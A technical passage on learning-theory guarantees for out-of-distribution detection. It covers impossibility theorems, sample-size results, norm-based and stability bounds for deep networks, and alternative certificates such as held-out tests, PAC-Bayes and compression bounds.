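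The learner can accept the inputs it has seen and reject the rest, but this requires an enormous sample. The CIFAR format, with 32 × 32 pixels, three colours and 256 levels per colour, allows about $10^{7398}$ images. The worst case in Garov and Chaudhuri's version of the no-free-lunch theorem has $3n$ possible inputs, with the ID probability spread evenly over a random $2n$ of them and the outliers on the other $n$. A sample of size $n$ covers at most half of the ID inputs and gives no way to distinguish the rest from outliers, so the expected risk is at least the smaller of $\pi$ and $(1-\pi)/2$, or 0.25 at $\pi=0.5$. This lower bound holds until the sample is larger than a third of the number of possible images.

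### Sample sizes that depend on the distribution

Fang and colleagues use a definition that requires uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every pair in the family. Garov and Chaudhuri also study non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm must still reach an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, but the sample size can be set during training. The algorithm must eventually stop, although the number of samples it needs can be arbitrarily large for some distributions.

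The distinction matters when every outlier is more than a known distance $\tau$ from the ID region. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of some training point. Since training points lie in the ID region, the algorithm rejects every outlier regardless of sample size, and only its false rejections depend on the number of samples.

Suppose first that the ID region has a diameter of at most $D$ in $d$ dimensions. It fits into a grid of about $M=(2\sqrt d\,D/\tau)^d$ cubes, each so small that one training point makes the detector accept the entire cube. Cubes with an ID probability below $\varepsilon/M$ hold at most $\varepsilon$ of the ID probability in total, so missing them does little harm. The chance that $N$ samples all miss a particular one of the other cubes is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N/M}$. Adding this up over at most $M$ cubes gives a failure probability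 of at most $\delta$ for

$$N=\frac M\varepsilon\log\frac M\delta .$$

The paper prints $\log(M/\varepsilon)$, which gives a failure probability of $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$.

With $D=1$, $\tau=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, four dimensions require 4,096 cubes and about 930,000 samples. Sixteen dimensions require $1.8\times10^{19}$ cubes. Real ID data may occupy only a small part of the grid, and then fewer samples are enough. Otherwise, the guarantee is of little practical use for high-dimensional data.

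Without a limit on the diameter, uniform learnability fails. The no-free-lunch construction works with points $2\tau$ apart, so for every fixed sample size some pair has a large expected risk. Non-uniform learning is still possible. The algorithm draws an initial sample, then $\frac2\varepsilon\log\frac2\delta$ more (148 in the example), and measures their greatest distance from the initial one. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the ball of that radius around the initial sample contains at least $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the ID probability. The algorithm then uses the grid argument inside the ball, with $\varepsilon/2$ and $\delta/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The radius, and hence the total number of samples, is finite for each distribution, but no single bound holds for all distributions.

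Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results under other assumptions. In the table, each "no" means that the assumption alone does not guarantee learnability.

| Assumption about ID inputs and outliers | Uniformly learnable | Non-uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| More than $\tau$ apart | If the ID region has a known maximum diameter | Yes |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes gradually | If the ID region has a known maximum diameter | Yes |
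| No overlap, and the ID region is convex in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | No | Yes |

A density with a known maximum rate of change rules out the tiny gap filled with outliers. If the ID region is convex, the natural detector accepts the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull never includes an outlier, but if nearly all ID inputs lie on a circle, it touches the circle only at the training points, so the detector rejects almost all new ID inputs. An ID distribution with a density cannot concentrate on a boundary like this.

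Fang and colleagues prove another positive result for families with finitely many ID distributions. Detection is learnable in this setting if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single detector is nearly optimal both for it and for all the OOD distributions that may accompany it. They motivate the setting by noting that developers have finitely many ID datasets, but having a dataset such as CIFAR-10 does not show that its underlying distribution belongs to a known finite list.

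### What the positive bounds add

The Rademacher bounds in earlier sections also hold for every OOD distribution, but they assume that the training outliers come from that distribution. A single such outlier would show which case applies in the example with cases A and B, and would reveal $y$ in the example with the gap. If the training outliers come from another distribution, the bound needs a shift term, which can be as large as 1 here. The impossibility theorems don't affect the ID half of a Rademacher bound, because it needs no outliers.

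Assumptions about the outliers can sometimes replace a sample of them. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable for a family of pairs of ID and outlier distributions if the equal mixture of each pair has a density between $1/b$ and $b$, relative to a fixed measure of volume. They also assume that the class of detectors has limited complexity and contains a perfect detector for each pair. These assumptions make a Rademacher bound on missed outliers possible without any training outliers, as a short calculation shows.

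Choose a detector that accepts every ID training point and otherwise accepts as little volume as possible. The perfect detector was also available, so the chosen one accepts no more volume in total. Any volume it wrongly accepts outside the ID region is therefore at most the volume it wrongly rejects inside. The ID density is at least $2/b$ inside the region, so a false-rejection rate of $R_{\text{in}}$ corresponds to a rejected volume of at most $bR_{\text{in}}/2$. The OOD density is at most $2b$, so the share of missed outliers is at most $b^2R_{\text{in}}$. The detector makes no errors on the ID sample, and the general theorem gives

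$$R_{\text{out}}\le b^2\left(2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G_{\text{in}})+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta .$$

For threshold rules on 10,000 ID points and $\delta=0.05$, the bracketed term is about 0.028, so with $b=2$ the detector misses at most about 11% of outliers. However, we cannot use the ID sample to confirm the value of $b$ or a separation of $\tau$.

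### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that common detectors measure something other than whether an input is OOD. They say that some detectors confuse label uncertainty with unfamiliarity, and they also describe problems with detectors that measure distances between a network's features. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as outliers. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped, and a common distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

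Even when the features contain useful information, there may be no way to tell which of them the detector should use. For networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the same distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. Finding those directions required using the outliers, and the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others. This is a practical counterpart of the conflict between cases A and B.

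More ID data does not necessarily improve detection. Some detectors use uncertainty about the network's parameters as a sign that an input is OOD. That uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, and in one experiment by Li and colleagues this made detection worse. An accurate model of the ID density has a different limitation, because the best score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density and so depends on both.

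Li and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed ID inputs of mean 0 and outliers of mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking inputs by ID density is the same as ranking them by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking by the input's value is optimal and gives 0.92.

Training on outliers can also reduce classification accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained normally and the other with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most OOD sets with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered classification accuracy on ordinary ID images, and by over 10% on familiar objects under changed image conditions. The network had learned to give uncertain predictions for a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly. Guarantees for detection on the original ID and OOD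 distributions do not cover this drop in accuracy.

### The case for detection

Making a classifier more accurate under changed conditions does not help it with an object from an unknown class, since every available label is wrong. Li and colleagues accept this distinction and find that training on large, varied datasets generally improves detection. They also tested an explicit "unseen" class, which worked when the test outliers resembled the training outliers. The accuracy loss is a reason to be careful with outlier exposure, but a separate detector network could use the same outliers without changing the classifier's predictions. The detector might still reject familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

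The impossibility theorems concern the worst pair in a family, and a detector can be useful even if it falls short of the best one. In the example with normal distributions, suppose the outliers could have a mean of 2 or −2. Ranking by value gives an AUROC of 0.92 in one case and 0.08 in the other, while ranking by distance from 0 gives 0.86 in both. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because nobody chooses the test distribution to defeat the detector.

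A weak detector can also be worth using. Suppose 10% of inputs are outliers, and the detector catches 40% of them while rejecting 5% of ID inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, it catches 40 outliers that the classifier would otherwise have labelled as familiar objects, and wrongly rejects 45 ID inputs. This is worthwhile if missing an outlier is at least 1.125 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting an ID input.

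## Why the bounds say little about trained deep networks

If the test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers, the bound needs no shift term, and the general theorem covers a deep network trained to separate ID inputs from outliers. But for networks of realistic size, the complexity term is usually large enough to make the bound vacuous.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) assigned each CIFAR-10 training image one of the ten labels at random, then trained standard networks with the usual settings. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance level. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and its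 test accuracy was 85.75%. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could also fit random labels when the images were pure noise.

This result also applies to a detector that rejects an image if the network's predicted class is one of the first five. A random label then becomes a random decision to accept or reject, so a network that fits every random label also matches every random sign. The complexity of the class is therefore about ½, the maximum for outputs of 0 and 1. (Zhang and colleagues give it as 1 because they use outputs of ±1.) With 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the general theorem limits the gap to $2\times0.5+0.005$, which is more than 1. The 0.005 comes from McDiarmid's inequality, so a sharper concentration inequality would hardly change the bound.

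Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ parameters can produce any labelling of $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ values each. The first layer projects the inputs onto a line, keeping them distinct. Each of $n$ ReLU units starts to rise just before one of the projected points, so it affects only that point and those further along. Choosing the units' output weights in order along the line then gives each point the right label without changing the output for earlier points. For 50,000 CIFAR images with 3,072 values each, this takes 103,072 parameters.

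In the experiment, the gap between training and test error was 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true ones, for the same network, images and sample size. A bound that depends only on the network, images and sample size has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 0.90 for the true labels too. This applies to bounds based on the VC dimension as well as those based on Rademacher complexity.

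Inception still fitted the random labels perfectly when trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, although another network, AlexNet, did not converge. With true labels, removing weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 86.03% to 85.75%. These results are evidence against the hope of Katz-Samuels and colleagues that weight decay keeps the WOODS network simple enough for their bound.

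*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that training does not search only a simple class of functions, since it would have failed on the random labels if it did. But training could still return a simple function when one fits the data and a complicated one otherwise. To benefit from this, a bound has to depend on the trained network, for instance through the size of its weights.

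### Bounds based on the size of the weights

The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes the basic rule that the Lipschitz constant of stacked layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU units never increase distances, so a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

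Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky used this product in a widely cited bound from 2017. The error rate is at most the share of training points with a margin below $\gamma$, plus a complexity term. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give this term, apart from constants and logarithms, as

$$\frac{b}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L}s_k\;\left(\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{\|W_k-Z_k\|_{2,1}}{s_k}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

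Here $b$ is the length of the longest input, $s_k$ is the spectral norm of layer $k$, $Z_k$ is the layer's weight matrix before training, and $W_k$ is its weight matrix after training. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so a wide network can have a small bound if its weights are small and changed little during training.

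The main difficulty is the product of the spectral norms. For ten layers of spectral norm 3, with $b=\gamma=1$ and 50,000 training points, the part before the large bracket is $3^{10}/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 264. If every ratio in the sum were 1, the bracket would multiply this by 32. Even without the bracket, reducing the term to 1 would take about 3.5 billion training points.

A larger margin would tighten the bound, and such a network could in principle have margins in the tens of thousands. But an input could reach them only if it lay along the most-stretched direction of every layer in turn. The product of the layers' spectral norms accounts for this worst case, while margins on real data are usually far smaller.

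Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir reduced the additional dependence on depth in 2018, but their bound still contains a product of layer norms. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, separate the effects of depth and scale by defining a norm whose unit ball contains ReLU networks with layers that do not amplify their inputs. In these networks, the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most 1. In many cases, their bounds on the complexity of this ball grow only mildly with depth. However, a ball's complexity is proportional to its radius, which must be at least the trained network's norm for the ball to contain the network. If the absolute weights entering each unit add up to 3 instead of 1, that norm can again be around $3^{10}$ for ten layers.

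### A bound for a detector trained across data sets

Fu and Fan (2025) calculate a complexity term of this kind for UniOD, an outlier detector that learns from many labelled data sets and then finds outliers in new, unlabelled ones without further training. UniOD represents each data set as five matrices of similarities between its points, each at a different length scale. Graph neural networks and transformers process these matrices, and a final classifier labels each point.

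The points in a data set are not independent here, because each similarity depends on two of them. Fu and Fan therefore treat a whole data set as a single draw, which is sound. The sample size is then the number of data sets, $M=15$, rather than the many thousands of points in them.

Their proof, like SAL's, combines coverings at different scales through Dudley's entropy integral. The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them on the sample. The integral comes from approximating each function first by its nearest neighbour in a coarse covering and then correcting this approximation with finer and finer coverings. The finer coverings contain more functions, but the corrections are smaller. Adding up their contributions gives, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

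$$\mathfrak R_M\le4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt M}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}\;d\varepsilon$$

for losses between 0 and 1, where $\varepsilon$ is the root mean square difference between two functions' losses on the $M$ data sets. In this scaling, the limit that Fu and Fan derive for the covering number is $\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)\le v/(M\varepsilon^2)$, where $v$ depends on the network's weights and the data. The integral is then at most $\sqrt{v/M}\,\ln(1/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1/M$ and the version of the general theorem that uses the empirical complexity, the result is

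$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\frac8M+\frac{24\sqrt v\,\ln M}{M}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}} .$$

With $M=15$ data sets and $\delta=0.05$, the last term, which comes from McDiarmid's inequality, is 1.05. This term alone makes the bound vacuous, unlike in the random-label example. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,660 data sets.

The term with $v$ is much larger. It contains the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices. With four graph layers of three matrices each and a final classifier with three more, doubling every weight multiplies the term by $2^{15}$, or about 33,000. Fu and Fan suggest keeping the spectral norms small through normalisation. Even with all norms set to 1, including those of the similarity matrices, the term is about 6,000 for layers up to 1,024 units wide. But the similarity matrices have large norms. For 1,000 points at roughly equal distances, the norm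 is about 900 at the widest length scale, and the bound contains its fourth power.

Fu and Fan read the theorem as predicting better results with more training data sets, and their results did improve when they increased $M$ from 1 to 15. However, $\sqrt v$ includes the total size of the input features, which grows like $\sqrt M$, so the largest term in the bound is proportional to $\ln M/\sqrt M$. This ratio rises from 0.63 at $M=3$ to 0.73 at $M=10$ and is still 0.70 at $M=15$, so the term does not explain the improvement.

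The proof also leaves out part of the complexity. It covers the class of transformers by covering the possible inputs and passing them through a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant. But in Rademacher complexity the inputs are fixed and the weights vary, so the covering should contain transformers with different weights. The step for the final classifier has the same gap. Fixing both gaps would make the bound larger.

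UniOD's average AUROC on 15 test data sets was 78.9%, compared with 76.0% for a simple nearest-neighbour method. If we treat the test data sets as independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the average AUROC on future data sets is at least 47%, with 95% confidence. So 15 data sets are too few for even this direct test to rule out chance performance. A guarantee on the average would also allow large differences between data sets. UniOD's AUROC was 99.7% on one set of satellite images and 51.2% on a set of heart-rate recordings.

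### When more data makes the bound larger

Nagarajan and Kolter measured how norm-based bounds for networks change with the sample size. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on the handwritten digits of MNIST until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least like $n^{0.4}$. As a result, the bounds grew like $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of 2.7 and increased the bounds by a factor of 4.8.

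These networks were trained on one image at a time. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal. Measuring distances from a better centre than the starting point would not solve the problem, because two networks with the same starting point but independent training samples also ended up further apart as the sample size increased.

Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), attributes the bounds' fundamental weakness to uniform convergence itself. Another possible explanation is that the network's outputs have tall, narrow peaks at the training points, which would make margins there unrepresentative, but the thesis finds no strong evidence for this.

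### Good detectors that uniform convergence cannot certify

Nagarajan and Kolter construct examples in which the bound is vacuous even for the smallest function class, which contains only what training would return for real data. Shrinking the class is a natural response to the random-label experiment, and these examples show that the bound can still be vacuous afterwards. Their linear example, rescaled and restated for OOD detection, works as follows.

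Let $y=1$ for an outlier and $y=-1$ for an ID input, with both equally common. Each input consists of a weak signal $ya$ and a long vector $z$ of random noise, with $D$ independent, normally distributed coordinates of mean zero and variance $1/D$. The noise vector has a length of about 1, and two different noise vectors are nearly at right angles. Starting from zero, gradient descent on a simple linear loss gives weights proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$. Multiplying an input's score by its label gives a number that is positive if the decision is correct. On a new input, this number is

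$$na^2+y\Big\langle z,\sum_i y_iz_i\Big\rangle .$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $D=10^8$ and $a^2=1/(8n)$, the signal contributes $0.125$, and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about $0.01$. The detector errs only if the noise deviates by more than twelve standard deviations, so it is almost perfect.

Reversing the noise in every training input, while leaving the signals and labels unchanged, gives a reversed sample. The original detector's weights contain each training input's noise, and the reversed input has the same noise with the opposite sign. The number is therefore about $0.125-1=-0.875$, and the detector misclassifies every input in the reversed sample.

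The reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. So for almost any sample, training could have returned the detector trained on the reversed copy, which has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on this sample. Two-sided uniform convergence therefore fails by almost the maximum possible amount, although every detector in the class is nearly perfect. Nagarajan and Kolter prove similar results for a wide ReLU network and for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations.

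The failure is in the harmless direction, since the empirical risk is far above the expected risk. The quantity $\Phi$ in the general theorem measures only how far the expected risk lies above the empirical risk, so here it is practically zero. But the random signs in Rademacher complexity are symmetric, so twice the complexity bounds the mean largest gap in either direction. Twice the complexity must therefore be close to 1 in this example, which makes the theorem's bound vacuous. Restricting the class to detectors with a small expected risk, and then noting that $\Phi$ is small, does not help because it assumes what the bound is supposed to prove.

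Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 with *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained predictor and separately bound the difference between the two predictors' risks. In the example, the substitute can ignore the noise coordinates and use only the signal. It belongs to a tiny class and almost always agrees with the trained detector on new inputs. Uniform convergence can therefore still explain why the detector works, but a guarantee would require knowing enough about the distribution to find the substitute and bound the difference.

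Another reply, by Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro in the same year, considers only predictors that fit the training sample perfectly. They show that uniform convergence over this smaller set can explain learning in a linear regression problem where it fails over all predictors of similar norm. In the detector example, the restriction excludes the problematic detector because it misclassifies the whole sample. However, the restricted set depends on the sample, so the standard proof no longer applies and each problem needs its own analysis. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

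### Recent refinements

Several newer bounds take the training algorithm into account. In *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) consider only the networks that the optimiser passes through during training. This set depends on the sample, whereas the general proof requires a set chosen independently of it. They therefore assume stability instead, meaning that changing one training point changes the losses along the training path by at most $\beta$, on average over the optimiser's randomness.

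The proof exchanges $J$ of the $n$ training points for fresh ones. The networks trained on the new sample are independent of the $J$ points removed, so symmetrisation works on those points. Stability limits the effect of the exchange to $J\beta$. The expected value of the largest gap along the path is then at most

$$2\,\mathbb E\,\mathfrak R_J+2J\beta ,$$

where $\mathfrak R_J$ is the complexity of the visited networks on $J$ fresh points. A larger $J$ lowers the complexity but increases the cost of instability. For a class fixed in advance, $\beta$ is zero, and $J=n$ gives the usual bound on the mean of $\Phi$.

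Tuci and colleagues estimated the bound for two classifiers over 500 steps of fine-tuning, with different learning rates and batch sizes.

| Network and data | Largest measured gap | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.064 to 0.128 | 0.68 to 1.05 |
| GraphSAGE, digits converted to graphs | 0.046 to 0.055 | 0.48 to 0.76 |

These bounds are 8 to 15 times the measured gaps, much closer than a product of spectral norms would give. But they are estimates, because nobody can check stability on all possible inputs. Tuci and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from 500 held-out points and describe it as optimistic. The reported values also appear to be averages over those points, whereas the theorem requires a $\beta$ that holds for every input.

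The result also holds only on average over training samples. McDiarmid's inequality could give a high-probability version under a stronger form of stability, in which replacing one training point never changes any loss by more than $\beta$. The largest gap then changes by at most $1/n+2\beta$, and the square-root term is $1+2n\beta$ times its usual size. For $n=50{,}000$, $\beta=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.05$, that term rises from 0.005 to 0.06.

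Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, show that gradient descent keeps the weights of a very wide network near their starting point. Within that region the network is almost linear in its weights, so its Rademacher complexity is small. They assume that a linear classifier could separate the data with a margin $\gamma$, using the untrained network's gradients as features. Apart from constants and logarithms, the expected loss of a network with $L$ layers, averaged over the training steps, is then at most

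$$\frac{L^6}{n\gamma^2}.$$

This bound falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ and grows only polynomially with depth. For five layers, 50,000 points and $\gamma=1$, the formula gives 0.31. But the theorem requires a width of at least $n^3L^{16}d/\gamma^8$, where $d$ is the number of input values, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In this example, that is more than $10^{25}$ units per layer. At $\gamma=0.1$, the bound rises to 31 and the required width to more than $10^{33}$.

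The assumption as printed requires only that the training points be separated. But the proof uses the separating direction to define the function class and to compare expected with empirical loss, so the same direction must work for every sample. In experiments on an artificial problem whose label depends on two of the $d$ coordinates, the test error was about $0.15\,d^2/n$, as the theory predicts. The networks had two layers of width 128, far narrower than the theorem requires. One of the two experiments used $d=6$, which allows only 64 different inputs.

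*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) adapts Rademacher complexity to the optimiser. It fixes the network's current weights and measures how well the random errors in a batch's gradient can align with the updates the optimiser might make. This gives a lower bound on how much one update reduces the expected loss. For a batch of 128 and $\delta=0.05$, the concentration term alone is 0.22 times the largest possible gradient error along an update. The result does not bound the generalisation gap of the finished network. It also requires a fresh batch from the distribution at each step. If the batches come from a fixed training set, the "expected" loss in the theorem is the average over that set. In one experiment, a method that used estimated complexities to choose between two optimisers reached a lower loss than either alone after 100 updates of a large language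 model.

None of these experiments involved an OOD detector. Tuci and colleagues' approach would be the easiest to transfer, because a detector that learns from labelled outliers is a binary classifier. But the outlier sample would need a separate stability estimate, because outliers are often scarce, and each one then has more influence on the trained detector.

### What a practitioner can certify instead

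An error bound from a held-out test needs no complexity term, so it does not depend on the size of the network. Inception misclassified 14.25% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If those images played no part in training or model selection, its expected error is at most 15.5% with 95% confidence, while the Rademacher bound for the same network exceeds 100%. A held-out test of a detector bounds only that detector's error on data from the same sources as the test data, and it does not explain why the detector works.

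If all the data are needed for training, one can freeze the features of an existing network and train only a small head on them, such as a linear score. The worked linear bound then applies, provided that the features were learned from other data. A useful class should be unable to fit random labels on a large sample, and this class meets that requirement. A linear rule with $p$ weights can match about half of all labellings of $2p$ points, but almost none for much larger samples. With 2,048 features, $2p$ is about 4,000, so the rule can match almost no labellings of 50,000 points. The bound applies to the head that training selects, but it does not guarantee that the features contain the information needed to recognise outliers, so the training error may be high.

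PAC-Bayes bounds apply to deep networks with random weights. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior distribution $P$ over the weights. Training then produces a distribution $Q$, for example by adding noise to the trained weights, and the detector draws new weights from $Q$ for each input. Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ for the average expected and empirical risks of these random detectors. A standard version of the bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

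$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution $Q$ from the prior $P$. If $P$ gives equal weight to $N$ detectors and $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\log N$, as in the bound for a finite class. For a deep network, more noise in the weights lowers the divergence but can increase the training error. Rana and colleagues mention that Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for deep networks in 2017 by choosing $Q$ to minimise a bound that includes this divergence.

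Both samples train the same network, so the full divergence enters the bound for each. With a divergence of 5,000, the square-root term is 0.22 for 50,000 ID images but 2.24 for 500 outliers. The certificate also applies only to the random detector. A majority vote over many draws of that detector errs only where at least half of them err, so its error rate is at most twice $R(Q)$, but no such simple rule bounds the error of the original network without noise.

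Compression bounds use the length of a network's description. If a code fixed in advance can describe the trained network in $b$ bits, the network is one of at most $2^b$ candidates. Hoeffding's inequality for a finite class then gives an allowance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 50,000 images, this is below 1 only if $b$ is at most about 144,000. Inception has 1.6 million parameters, so the code could use less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. Removing most of the weights and rounding the rest can shorten the description considerably, but the guarantee then applies to the compressed network. Nagarajan and Kolter note that extending such results to the original network is very difficult. One can deploy the compressed network instead if it detects outliers well enough.

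Compression bounds can be tighter for true labels than for random ones, unlike complexity bounds for a whole class. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that fits them all generally has no shorter description, so its bound is vacuous. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description. For outliers, however, the allowance depends on the size of the outlier sample. With 500 training outliers and $\delta=0.05$, an allowance of 0.1 limits the detector's description to about ten bits, enough to choose among roughly a thousand detectors.
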